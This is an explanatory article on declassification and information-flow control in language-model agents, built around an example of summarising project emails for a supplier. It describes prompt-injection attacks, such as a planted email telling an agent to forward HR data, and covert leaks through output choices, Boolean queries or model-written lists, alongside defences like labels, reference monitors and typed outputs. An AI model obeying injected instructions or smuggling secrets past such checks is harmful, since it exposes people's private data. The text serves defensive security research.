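# Declassification in language-model agents: releasing information derived from private data

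## Why agents need permission to release private data

In computer security, declassification is the deliberate release of information to someone who would otherwise not be allowed to receive it. This has become routine with language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools, such as a mail search or a calendar. People ask agents to read private data and pass on something made from it, such as a summary, an excerpt, or a free slot for a meeting. Banning agents from sending anything after they read private data would prevent many leaks, but it would also prevent them from doing these tasks.

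Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise the week's emails about the Harbour project and send the summary to Lee, who works for a supplier. The agent's search returns three emails.

| Email | Sender | Content | Who may read it | Could an attacker have shaped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Ben, a colleague | Project dates | Ana, Ben | No |
| E2 | Human resources (HR) | The salary of someone hired for the project | Ana, HR | No |
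| E3 | A stranger outside the company | Public text, possibly with instructions to the agent | Everyone | Yes |

Ana wants Lee to have the dates but not the salary, and she does not want the stranger to decide what Lee gets.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent loop in which a surrounding program gives the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. The program, not the model, runs any requested call, then appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again.

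For Ana's request, the model first asks for a mail search on "Harbour" and receives the three emails. It then asks to send Lee the summary with the email tool, and finally reports back to Ana. The sequence of calls is the trace of the run. The call that emails Lee is an external send, a tool call that delivers data to a recipient outside the agent. The exact content it delivers is the payload. Because every call has to pass through the surrounding program, that program is the natural place for a reference monitor, which is trusted code outside the model that checks every tool call before it runs.

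Ana's request and the stranger's email end up in the same conversation, which makes the agent vulnerable. If E3 contains a line telling the agent to forward the latest HR message to some address, the model may comply. This is prompt injection, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes as the model obeying instructions in data it was meant only to read. Costa and colleagues give an example close to Ana's situation, in which a user wants the emails on a project summarised and sent to a manager, and one email tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Training and input filters make such attacks less likely to work but can't guarantee that they fail. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections, every agent design that Costa and colleagues tested was vulnerable to practical attacks when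 policy checks were off. With suitable policies switched on, their own design stopped all the attacks in the benchmark.

An agent can also leak private data without an attacker tricking it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about building these checks into working agents, gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet allowed to see them, has also emailed him. After reading both emails, the agent can include Priya's figures in its reply to Marco.

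### Labels, and the label of a summary

Declassification comes from information-flow control, a line of security research that attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as the data changes form. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, here as a set of permitted readers. An integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced the data, and is either trusted or untrusted. E1 is therefore labeled ({Ana, Ben}, trusted), E2 is labeled ({Ana, HR}, trusted), and E3 is labeled (everyone, untrusted).

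Now suppose the agent writes a summary of E1 and E2. Whoever reads it may learn something from either email, so a permitted reader of the summary has to be a permitted reader of both. The summary's reader set is the intersection of the two:

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, HR} = {Ana}

The salary removes Ben from the permitted readers, and the dates remove HR. Adding E3 doesn't change who may read the summary, since everyone may read E3, but it changes the integrity label, because a single untrusted source makes the whole text untrusted. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a system of this kind, combines (R, t) and (R′, t′) into (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)), where untrusted ranks below trusted. The summary of all three emails is therefore labelled ({Ana}, untrusted). Integrity labels can also have more than two values. Costa and colleagues describe a version that lists everyone who could have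 written part of the data. These lists combine by union, so the label on the Harbour summary would name Ben, HR and the stranger.

The summary's label depends on its inputs, not its wording. A summary that omits the salary still carries {Ana}, because the model had E2 in its input and nobody can reliably tell from the output which inputs influenced it. This rule is sometimes too cautious. Costa and colleagues point to an alternative by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone. A dates-only summary regenerated from E1 would carry {Ana, Ben}, so Ben could read it.

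Before an external send, the system checks that every recipient belongs to the payload's reader set. Lee belongs to neither {Ana} nor {Ana, Ben}, so a send to Lee still fails the check. The reply to Marco fails too, since {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. Microsoft notes that if Priya had copied Marco into her email, the result would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply without asking anyone. Priya would then already have decided that Marco may know the figures, but nobody has recorded such a decision for Lee.

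### Noninterference

The classic guarantee in this field is noninterference: changing the secrets changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see. To state it for Lee, let m and m′ be two possible versions of Ana's mailbox, and write m ~ m′ if they agree on everything Lee may read. Let A(m) be what Lee receives when the agent runs on m. The agent is noninterfering towards Lee if

m ~ m′ implies A(m) = A(m′), for all m and m′.

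Suppose E1 gives a delivery date of 12 May in one mailbox and 26 May in another, and the mailboxes are otherwise identical. Lee may not read E1, so the two mailboxes count as the same for Lee, and noninterference requires that Lee receive the same message from both. A summary that states the date violates this requirement. So does one that omits the date but calls the project "on schedule" in one case and "two weeks late" in the other. Only messages that would be the same whatever E1 and E2 contained satisfy noninterference, and these are useless to Lee as a report on the project. The definition does not take Ana's wishes into account, so her asking for the email does not affect whether A(m) equals A(m′).

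Language models sample their output, so the same mailbox can lead to different messages. The definition therefore has to compare probability distributions. Lee must have the same chance of receiving each message from m as from m′. Garby and colleagues prove a slightly weaker property for every agent written in their programming language. This property allows the two runs to differ in whether they finish. They bound what this difference can reveal by showing that the statistical distance between the two distributions is at most the average of the two runs' probabilities of not finishing.

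The property is hard to satisfy because it covers more than copied text. In one example, an injected instruction makes an agent email the word "rich!" to an attacker if an account balance exceeds a threshold. The email contains none of the balance's digits, but the attacker learns from its arrival that the balance is above the threshold.

For this reason, Costa and colleagues choose not to enforce noninterference. They argue that enforcing it in an agent would essentially mean forbidding any call whose effects an outsider can observe after any call that may read a secret. They instead enforce a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which restricts the direct flow of data but not what an observer might infer from the agent's choice of calls. Explicit secrecy is more practical, but Ana's email would still be blocked, because their confidentiality check compares the recipients with the payload's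 readers and Lee is not one of those readers.

### "No external send after a private read"

The simplest rule an engineer might write forbids any external send after a private read. Costa and colleagues consider this ban too restrictive. It is an event-order rule, meaning that it constrains the sequence of tool calls. In temporal logic it is written G(read → G ¬send), where G means "at every point from here on."

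Developers can write rules of this form in existing tools. In the language described in Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules*, an arrow between two events matches whenever the second comes after the first, even if other steps come between them. Invariant Labs uses the arrow in a policy that raises an error when an agent fetches the user's inbox and later emails an address outside the company, which is what the agent does to carry out Ana's request.

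To see what goes wrong, suppose the agent has read E1 and E2 and then tries to send one of four messages.

| Message | Event-order rule | Reader-set check | Ana's wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Lee: a greeting copied from Ana's own request | Blocks | Allows | Send |
| To Ben: the dates, from E1 | Blocks | Allows | Send |
| To Lee: the dates, from E1 | Blocks | Blocks | Send |
| To Lee: the salary, from E2 | Blocks | Blocks | Do not send |

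The event-order rule must treat all four messages alike because it checks only the order of the calls, which is always a read followed by a send. Whether a message is a leak depends on its content, where that content came from and who receives it. The rule blocks even the greeting, which satisfies noninterference because the agent would have sent the same words whatever the emails contained. Exempting addresses inside the company, as the Invariant Labs policy does, lets the agent send Ben the dates, but it also lets the agent send him the salary, which he is not allowed to see.

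A teaching example in the same documentation shows this bluntness. Its rule raises an error if the user's message contains the word "send" and a call to the email tool follows. The example trace that triggers the error begins with the user asking the agent to send an email to Peter.

Event-order rules are still useful. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives cases in which each call is legitimate by itself and only the order is wrong, such as a refund issued before the required policy check. A guard that looks at one call at a time cannot catch these. One of the paper's contracts is similar to the Harbour rule but milder, since an agent that has read untrusted content may still send after it obtains a fresh confirmation. However, *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents with separate rules for flow and history, shows that a review between a read and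 a send does not establish that every input was reviewed. An agent could have E1 reviewed, merge it with an unreviewed E2, and still satisfy the history rule, although the label on the merged text would record E2.

The reader-set check does better in the table only if the agent keeps the emails apart and labels each payload by its own sources. If it keeps a single label for the whole conversation, that label shrinks to {Ana} once the agent has read E1 and E2, and the check blocks all four messages too. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no sequence of further reads clears a blocked recipient check, because reader sets can only shrink. If a condition requires that something has *not* happened earlier, violating it is also permanent, because no later event removes an entry from the log.

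These dead ends reduce the number of tasks agents complete. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that strict policies on tool calls have lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, even with no attack under way. The paper adds that the usual comparison exaggerates this loss, because it measures an agent that may never break the policy against an undefended agent whose every risky action is treated as if a person had approved it.

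The messages in the third and fourth rows both go to Lee, who is outside both reader sets. They differ because Ana has decided to let Lee have the dates but has made no such decision about the salary. Better tracking will not distinguish the two messages, because the labels are correct in both cases, so a policy needs a way to take Ana's decision as input.

### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification is a deliberate, permitted release of information to someone its label would otherwise exclude. In the Harbour case, it would either add Lee to the readers of the dates or permit one particular email to Lee despite the label. The permission doesn't change the content, so if the agent has included the salary in a text that Ana declassifies as "the dates", Lee gets the salary too.

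Endorsement, the decision to treat untrusted data as trusted, is the integrity counterpart of declassification. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence protected decisions, from declassification, which lets restricted data out. Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the benefit of endorsement with an untrusted email containing a ten-item to-do list. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten items; otherwise it needs ten separate approvals.

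Endorsement and declassification are separate operations, and a system that confuses them will make mistakes about both. Endorsing E3 would let the agent act on the stranger's instructions but would give Lee no right to the dates, and declassifying the dates to Lee would not make E3 any more trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that, in their language, relabelling data for either confidentiality or integrity preserves the guarantee for the other. The two operations do interact in one way, since an untrusted email must not influence the decision to declassify, a requirement known as robust declassification.

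Kolluri and colleagues built endorsement into their agent but not declassification. They argue that whether a private item may be released depends so much on the situation that it is better for a person to approve each tool call. This is a reason against blanket permission to declassify. When a person approves an email to Lee that contains private data, the approval still declassifies that data, but only for that email.

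How narrow it should be is an old question. The standard map of the possible answers comes from Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, which extends a workshop paper of 2005. They start from three ordinary programs that would be pointless if they released nothing. One publishes the average of a secret database of salaries. Another sells information and reveals it once the buyer has paid. The third checks passwords, and even a failed login tells the person at the keyboard that the guess was wrong. Noninterference rejects all three. What matters for such programs, in their view, is whether an attacker can use the release mechanism to extract more than anyone intended, and they sort the policies that address this along four dimensions:

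- *What* is released: the average may go out while the individual salaries stay secret, and the password check may reveal whether a guess matches but nothing else.
- *Who* controls the release: if a policy leaves this open, an attacker can hijack the mechanism and launder other secrets through it.
- *Where* in the system the release happens: giving the job to particular parts ensures that no other, possibly untrusted, part can release anything further.
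- *When* the release may happen: the seller's program may reveal the information after payment and not before.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for language-model agents, still cites these four dimensions as the way to classify release policies. Sabelfeld and Sands also considered "why" as a dimension but left it out, arguing that the reason for a release is specific to the application and belongs to the design work done before any code is written. This is less clear-cut for an agent. When the email tool was written, nobody knew that Lee would need the Harbour dates, and the reason for releasing them came only at run time, in Ana's request.

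## What may be released: limiting the content of a summary or excerpt

To turn Ana's wish about the dates and the salary into a policy, someone has to describe which information may leave the mailbox, precisely enough for a program to check a message against the description. Research on this "what" dimension of declassification began with short programs in which every line is known. Much of it also applies to agents, up to the point where the agent writes free text.

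### A release as a function of the secret

A release can be modelled as a function that takes the secret and returns whatever the observer sees. Suppose the secret is an integer h and a program publishes only its parity, that is, whether h is even or odd. An observer who sees "odd" can rule out every even number but can't tell 3 from 7. Sabelfeld and Sands describe this remaining uncertainty with an equivalence relation, which sorts the possible secrets into classes so that the observer can't distinguish two members of the same class. For parity the relation is

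m Parity n if and only if m mod 2 = n mod 2,

and it has two classes, the even numbers and the odd numbers. At one extreme, the relation All puts every integer into a single class, so the observer knows nothing. At the other, Id gives each integer a class of its own, so the observer knows the secret exactly.

To show that a program s releases no more than the parity, one assumes that the observer already knows the parity and proves that the output adds nothing to it:

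m Parity n implies s(m) = s(n), for all m and n.

Replacing Parity with All in this condition gives noninterference. A program that publishes whether h is positive fails the parity test, because 3 and −3 are both odd but lead to different outputs. Like the parity program, it publishes a single yes or no, but about a different property of h.

The same test works for the Harbour dates. Suppose Ana allows Lee to learn only the month of delivery. Then 12 May and 26 May fall into one class, and 2 June falls into another. "Delivery is due in May" passes, but "Delivery is due in late May" fails because it distinguishes 12 May from 26 May.

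### Delimited release

Few programmers would want to write down an equivalence relation. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, let them mark an expression in the program instead. They call it an escape hatch: an expression over secret data whose value the policy allows to go out. The parity program becomes

l := declassify(parity(h), low)

where l is a public variable and "low" is the public level. Each escape hatch induces an equivalence relation, in which two states belong to the same class if the expression has the same value in both.

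The guarantee that goes with escape hatches is delimited release. Let a program c contain the escape hatches e₁, …, eₙ, all of which release to the public. The program satisfies delimited release if, for all initial states M₁ and M₂:

if M₁ and M₂ agree on all public data, and eᵢ(M₁) = eᵢ(M₂) for every i, then the public outputs of c from M₁ and from M₂ agree.

The definition compares only runs that finish. With more than two levels, it repeats the condition for each level and counts only the escape hatches that release to that level or below. If a program has no escape hatches, the definition reduces to noninterference. If h itself is an escape hatch, the program may release anything about h. For an agent that samples its output, the definition compares probability distributions, as noninterference does.

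Delimited release lets a program reveal the value of an escape hatch only as computed from the initial data, before the program changes anything. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that may release the average of n salaries. An attacker who can add code to it copies the first employee's salary over all the others before the permitted line runs. The escape hatch is unchanged, but it now releases that employee's salary. To see why this violates delimited release, suppose two databases are identical except that the first two employees earn 2 and 3 in one, and 3 and 2 in the other. The initial averages are equal, so the outputs must be equal too, but the altered program prints 2 for one database and 3 for the other.

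*Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (Nuzzo, Dodson and colleagues, 2026) still uses this kind of two-run condition for compiled programs. Its example checks a one-time password and declassifies only whether it was accepted.

### A total that reveals one invoice

An agent can make a permitted expression reveal too much by changing what the expression applies to, without overwriting any data. Suppose Ana's company lets the agent tell Lee the total of the invoices selected in the company's accounting system, but not the individual amounts. Three invoices are selected, and the selection is public.

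| | Invoice 1 | Invoice 2 | Invoice 3 | Total of the initial selection | Total after the agent selects only invoice 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State M₁ | 400 | 250 | 350 | 1,000 | 400 |
| State M₂ | 250 | 400 | 350 | 1,000 | 250 |

The public selection and the value of the escape hatch are the same in both states, so Lee should receive the same message from both. If the agent first narrows the selection to invoice 1, he receives 400 in one state and 250 in the other, which violates delimited release. A monitor that checked only whether the number came from the "total" function would allow the message.

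Sabelfeld and Myers prevent this abuse with a type system, a set of rules that a compiler checks before the program runs. The central rule forbids a program from updating a variable and later using it in an escape hatch. The rule also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that replaces h with its parity and then declassifies h. An agent's monitor could apply the same idea by storing the selection when the company grants the permission and computing every total from that copy.

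Neither measure helps if the initial selection contains only one invoice. The total is then the amount of that invoice, and delimited release allows it because the policy does. The policy has to change, for example to "the total if the selection contains at least three invoices, and otherwise nothing". The definition allows such conditions because, as Sabelfeld and Sands note, escape hatches can combine secret and public data. Even this version leaks if the agent can send several totals, because subtracting the totals of two selections that differ by one invoice gives the amount of that invoice.

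Delimited release can't express some conditions, such as "the price or the delivery date, but not both", because it treats every escape hatch in the program as released. Sabelfeld and Myers suggest adding policies with an "or" to cover such cases.

### Restricting how a program uses the secret

Whether a program satisfies delimited release depends only on its inputs and outputs, so a policy that releases a reversible function of a secret also permits releasing the secret itself. Suppose a policy releases a copy of E2 encrypted with a fixed key. Different versions of E2 always encrypt to different texts, so the encrypted copy separates the possible secrets exactly as finely as E2 does, and a program that sends E2 in plain text satisfies the policy. Sabelfeld and Sands point out this problem for encryption and hashing, and say that the difficulty of inverting such functions lies outside the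 model.

Li and Zdancewic (2005), in *Downgrading Policies and Relaxed Noninterference*, also restrict the route from the secret to the output. In their system, a secret's label is a set of functions, each of which describes one permitted way to release it. The constant function releases nothing and the identity function releases everything. A program satisfies relaxed noninterference if it is equivalent to

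f (n₁ σ₁) … (nₖ σₖ)

where the σ's are secrets, each n is a function that the label of its secret permits, and f is code that mentions no secrets. The secrets can then affect the output only through the permitted functions. Li and Zdancewic define "equivalent" by a fixed list of rewriting rules. None of these rules undoes an encryption, so a program that sends the plain text doesn't have the required form.

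One of their policies lets a program release only the result of comparing the last 64 bits of a secret's hash with a public value. If the program also computes the hash modulo 3, the remainder stays secret because the policy permits no function that would release it. A later extension allows policies that cover several secrets at once, such as one that keeps two numbers secret but makes their sum public. For the invoices, such a policy could list the three amounts to be added, and an agent that narrowed the selection would have no permitted function for releasing the total.

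Restricting which computations may release a secret can slow a leak without limiting its eventual size. If the policy permits only a test of whether the password equals a guess, a program can still try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds the password. Li and Zdancewic accept this because the search time grows exponentially with the password's length. Other tests can leak a secret much faster. Sabelfeld and Myers describe an attack on an electronic wallet that recovers an n-bit balance by testing n times whether the balance is at least some threshold. For a 20-bit number, that takes 20 tests, while guessing can take about a million.

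In the equivalence-relation model, both tests are equivalent to releasing the whole secret, because a program that repeats them can tell any two values apart. Relaxed noninterference, by contrast, distinguishes them from a policy that releases the secret directly. Sabelfeld and Sands object that this distinction depends on the choice of rewriting rules, and that Li and Zdancewic do not clearly explain what their choice guarantees.

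### Is "a summary of E1" an escape hatch?

All of these policies rely on functions that a programmer wrote down. It is tempting to treat Ana's request in the same way and write

declassify(model("Summarise this email", E1), Lee)

The expression has the right form, but nobody has specified the function. Whether two versions of E1 produce the same summary depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the sampling, and the only way to find out is to run the model. The policy also gives Ana little protection, because anything the model writes counts as the summary. Suppose Ben's email mentions, next to the dates, that the company could accept a month's delay. Ana wouldn't want a supplier to know this, but a model could reasonably include it as one of the main points.

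The expression does restrict the model's input. If the model is given only E1 and public text, its output can't depend on any other secret. The escape hatch with a clear meaning is therefore the whole of E1, since every summary written from E1 alone satisfies that policy. If Ana would be willing to forward E1 to Lee, she can release any summary of it without further limits on the content. If she wouldn't, calling the text a summary doesn't protect the remark about the delay.

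If the model reads emails E1 and E2 together, the matching escape hatch covers both, including the salary. Regenerating the summary from E1 alone limits the escape hatch to E1.

A second model can also judge the finished text. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call receives the protected records and the proposed output, and returns "SAFE" only if the output is semantically unrelated to all of the records. If E1 is one of the protected records, this check rejects any summary that would be useful to Lee. If only E2 is protected, the check tests for the right thing, but it still doesn't define a function that Ana could inspect, because the permitted texts are whichever ones the judge accepts. In *Agent libOS*, such classifiers can stop a release or pass it to someone else for a decision, but can't authorise it.

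### Counting bits

A policy can limit how much information a function's output carries even if nobody can specify the function. An output with N possible values divides the secrets into at most N classes and has a capacity of log₂ N bits. Sabelfeld and Sands treat "how much" as an abstraction of "what", because it depends only on the number of classes, not on which secrets they contain.

| Output | Possible values | Capacity |
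|---|---|---|
| Whether the project is on schedule | 2 | 1 bit |
| The month of delivery | 12 | 3.6 bits |
| One meeting slot out of 20 | 20 | 4.3 bits |
| The delivery date, within one year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| A free/busy grid for 20 slots | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| 100 words, each from a list of 1,000 | 1,000¹⁰⁰ | about 997 bits |

The last row is a crude model of a short summary, but it shows the rough scale of its capacity. Any whole number up to a million fits into 20 bits, so the summary's wording could encode the salary almost fifty times over without using a digit. The scheduling rows show how much a better-chosen output can reduce capacity. If Lee needs only one meeting time, a single slot has less than a quarter of the capacity of the full grid.

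Capacity limits what an observer learns on average, but a single answer can reveal more. Suppose the agent always offers Lee the earliest free slot, and Lee considers each of the 20 slots equally likely to be free or busy. He learns about 2 bits on average. But if the agent offers slot 15, he learns that the first 14 slots are busy and the 15th is free, which is 15 bits about the calendar. If the agent instead picked a free slot at random, Lee would learn for certain only that this slot is free. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe in *MNC* that a schedule may still reveal a private reason after someone has removed words like "medical" from it.

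An excerpt can release information through the copied text and through the choice of what to copy. Line numbers, such as "lines 3 to 5 of E1", fully specify an excerpt, so a model that chooses the lines can return only the numbers and leave the copying to ordinary code. The payload then contains Ben's words and no text written by the model. A twelve-line email has 78 runs of consecutive lines, so the choice can carry at most 6.3 bits about anything else the model has read. The copied lines may still contain Ben's remark about the delay.

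*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar handoff in an agent that fixes software bugs. The model that reads the bug report passes only a file number and line numbers to the model that repairs the code. To stop prompt injection, the authors allow four data types that can't carry an instruction: integers, floating-point numbers, Booleans (true or false) and choices from a fixed list. Attacks stopped succeeding in all three case studies.

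A type that is safe against injection can still allow far too many possible values to keep data secret. An integer with no upper limit, for example, can encode any text. A sentence of 40 characters, at 8 bits each, becomes a number of at most 97 digits. A release policy therefore needs to specify a range as well as a type.

The calendar study by Jacob and colleagues also shows how a test can overlook small releases. They planted a code word in the description of every calendar event and counted an attack as successful if the word appeared in an email the agent sent. This test detects copied descriptions, but not what the proposed meeting times reveal about when the user is busy.

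### Output types in FIDES

Costa and colleagues built output types into the labels of their agent, FIDES. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name. To get information about the content, the planning model sends a question and an output type to a quarantined model, a separate language model that processes untrusted data and has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable whose label has the form (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the usual security label and μ is the output type.

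FIDES orders the types by capacity, for example

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

where an enum is a choice from a fixed list and a string is free text. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the security labels combine as before and the type becomes the larger of the two. For E1, the answer to "Is the project on schedule?" carries the label (({Ana, Ben}, trusted), bool), and a free-text summary carries (({Ana, Ben}, trusted), string). Lee is outside the reader set in both cases. A policy can nevertheless make an exception for the Boolean and refuse the string.

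Costa and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example about integrity, in which a user asks the agent to check three untrusted emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model first answers yes or no, and the planning model reads the answer. A second query extracts the meeting details into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planning model reading it. The policy can allow the first answer because the untrusted emails influence the plan by only one bit. Costa and colleagues note that the same labels can support declassification, since a small output also limits how much secret information can leak.

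Constrained decoding makes the type reliable. A language model produces text one token at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates, and constrained decoding removes every candidate that would break the required format. If the format is a Boolean, the output is "true" or "false", even if E3 contains an instruction to write out the salary.

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of the answer but not its meaning. The model may misread the email or answer a different question from the one it received. A Boolean type limits the equivalence relation to at most two classes but doesn't determine how inputs are divided between them. If the quarantined model has read E2, "true" could mean that the salary is above 80,000.

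The bound can also fail in two other ways. First, combining two Booleans gives the type bool again, so a policy that checks each value separately would accept twenty answers to "Is this slot free?", which together make up the whole 20-bit grid. Second, an enum's items must be fixed before anyone reads the secret. If a model writes the list after reading E2, an item can contain the salary, and a list with only that item has a nominal capacity of zero bits.

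FIDES's results on AgentDojo don't show how well typed releases work in practice. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it. They also created variables based only on integrity labels, so the tests provide little evidence about releasing confidential data by type.

### When one bit is the secret

A limit on size can block what Ana wants to share and allow what she wants to withhold. She wants Lee to have the delivery date, which takes up to 8.5 bits, but not the one-bit answer to "Does the new hire earn more than 80,000?" A five-bit limit would block the date and allow the salary answer. That answer can also reveal more than its size suggests. If Lee thought there was only a 1% chance that the answer was yes, learning that it is yes gives him log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information.

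This objection defeats policies that consist only of a size limit. It is weaker against policies that also name the fields they release, because the name determines which question the answer is supposed to address. FIDES can already label each field of a tool's result separately, and Xu and colleagues describe a scheduling policy that releases only two fields, one for whether a slot is feasible and one for the selected slot. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) also permits narrow values, such as a time interval issued by trusted code, but does not extend this permission to broad explanations in natural language.

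For Harbour, Ana could allow Lee a form with two fields:

| Field | Source | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | E1 | Any date in the coming year |
| Status | E1 | "on schedule" or "late" |

The quarantined model fills in the form, and ordinary code inserts the values into a fixed sentence. There are 365 × 2 = 730 possible messages, so the capacity is 9.5 bits, about a hundredth of the free-text summary's. The form has no field for Ben's remark about the delay.

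The field names alone don't ensure that the model fills in the fields accurately, so the "source" column matters too. If the model had also read E2, it could encode the salary in its choice among the 730 combinations, narrowing a figure of up to a million to a range of about 1,400. With only E1 in its input, it doesn't have the salary to encode.

Lee can't learn from the form why the date moved or what Ben suggests doing about it. Ana could add a field for the reason with a short list of permitted answers, but this works only for reasons she can anticipate. If Lee needs an explanation in Ben's or the model's own words, Ana must either be willing to let him see everything in E1 or read the text herself before it goes out.

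## Who may authorise a release, and who may receive it

A policy that limits the content of each release can still reveal the whole secret if the wrong person controls how the policy is used. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a policy that allows the release of up to four digits of a credit card number at each purchase, for instance for a shop's logs. The policy does not specify who picks the digits. An attacker who can pick them can get digits 1 to 4 at the first purchase, 5 to 8 at the second, and all sixteen after four purchases. If the shop always released the last four digits, further purchases would reveal no new digits.

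A release raises two questions for an agent: whose decision makes it legitimate, and who gets the data. In the Harbour case, the obvious answers, Ana and Lee, are incomplete because Ana didn't write E1 or E2 and "Lee" is a name, not an address. The agent can also get one answer right and the other wrong. Ben might agree that Lee should have the dates, and the agent might then email a different Lee. Or the agent might find the right Lee and send him a salary that HR never agreed to release.

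### Owners and readers

The reader set {Ana} on the Harbour summary shows that Lee may not read it, but does not show who could change that. *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) adds this information by making each label a list of policies, each written "owner: readers". The owner is the person, group or role whose data the policy protects. A user may read the data only if every policy in the label allows it.

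Suppose Ben owns the restriction on E1 and HR owns the restriction on E2. The labels are then {Ben: Ana, Ben} and {HR: Ana, HR}, and a summary of both emails carries both policies:

{Ben: Ana, Ben; HR: Ana, HR}

Only Ana appears in both reader lists, so the result so far is the same as intersecting two reader sets. The owners matter once somebody wants to add Lee as a reader. A program that runs with an owner's authority may add readers to that owner's policy or delete the policy, but it can't change or delete another owner's policy.

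| Who has added Lee | Ben's policy | HR's policy | Who may read the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Ana, Ben | Ana, HR | Ana |
| Ben | Ana, Ben, Lee | Ana, HR | Ana |
| Ben and HR | Ana, Ben, Lee | Ana, HR, Lee | Ana, Lee |

The formal rule lets a program change a label L₁ to L₂ if

L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A

where ⊑ means "is at most as restrictive as" and ⊔ puts the policies of two labels together. L_A stands for the program's authority. For each owner the program acts for, it contains the strictest policy that owner could have, one with no readers at all. The condition holds if every policy in L₁ has a counterpart on the right that is at least as strict and belongs to the same owner, or to someone entitled to act for that owner.

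A program with only Ben's authority may not add Lee to both policies. L_A is {Ben: }, which is stricter than Ben's original policy, so Ben's part of the condition holds. HR's part fails because the only HR policy on the right-hand side now admits Lee, which makes it looser than HR's original policy. If the program also has HR's authority, L_A contains {HR: } as well, and the change is legal.

Ana is a reader in both policies but owns neither. A program running with only her authority can show her the summary but can't add Lee as a reader, so in this model permission to read doesn't include permission to release.

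Myers and Liskov designed the model for parties who don't trust each other. In their main example, Bob prepares his tax form with a program from a firm called Preparer, which has a secret database. The intermediate results carry the label {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}, so nobody may read them. A small part of the program, running with Preparer's authority, then removes Preparer's policy from the finished form. Bob's policy stays in place, so Bob can read the form and the program still can't send it to anyone else. With a simpler design that stored one list of owners and one list of readers, the system would not record which owner had imposed which restriction, so it could not work out what one owner's consent changes.

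Some releases need approval from two people together, and others need it from only one of the two. Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues (2021), in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization*, write the combined authority of two parties as p ∧ q and the authority of either one as p ∨ q. A company could place the delivery dates under Ana ∨ Ben, so that either can release them, and the salary under HR ∧ the new employee, so that both must agree to release it.

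### Is Ana's request enough?

The label model enforces ownership, but someone must first decide who owns what. If the company treats an email as belonging to its recipient, E1 has the label {Ana: Ana, Ben}, and Ana's request alone is enough to authorise the release.

There is a good case for letting Ana release Ben's email without asking him. She could forward it by hand, and an ordinary mail program wouldn't ask Ben first. If the agent has stricter rules than she does, she will mostly learn to copy the text into an email herself, where no monitor sees it. An email's reader set also tends to come from its address line, which shows whom Ben wrote to but not whom he meant to exclude. And a week of project email may have a dozen authors, so each request for consent would tell one more person what Ana is discussing with a supplier.

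Research on prompt injection also assumes that the user is trusted. Costa and colleagues treat user messages as trusted, and *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a defence for agents that keep data between tasks, uses the user's query to define the authorised task. These assumptions establish whose instructions the agent should follow, but not whose data it may release.

The case for asking the data's owner is clearest when the user holds someone else's private data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses a running example in which Jane's agent has access to Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's former wife, Emily, tries to extract it. Jane may read the diagnosis, but few people would say that her agreement is enough to send it to Emily. FlowSeal, the paper's defence, therefore requires authorisation from the data owner. The agent files a request naming the records, the recipient, the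 purpose and the channel, and a summary of two records needs authorisation for both.

E2 is closer to Mark's diagnosis than to an ordinary work email. It is unclear whether its owner is HR, which wrote the message, the new employee, whom it describes, or the employer, which may have promised to keep salaries confidential, but the owner is not plausibly Ana. She has a much stronger claim to authorise the release in E1, because telling a supplier when to deliver is probably part of her job.

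Groups can express this. In the decentralised label model, the members of a group can act for it, so they can both read and control its data. The company could create a group "Harbour" with Ana and Ben as members and label E1 {Harbour: Harbour}. Ana could then add Lee to the readers of E1 on her own authority. E2 would remain under HR, so the salary would stay blocked even if Ana asked for it. Myers and Liskov note that acting for someone conveys all of that party's powers or none, and suggest splitting it into separate relations for reading and for declassifying. A trainee on the project could then read the emails but not release them.

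This seems a better default than either extreme, though it depends on someone sorting the data sensibly. Ana's authority over E1 would cover both the dates and Ben's remark that the company could live with a month's delay.

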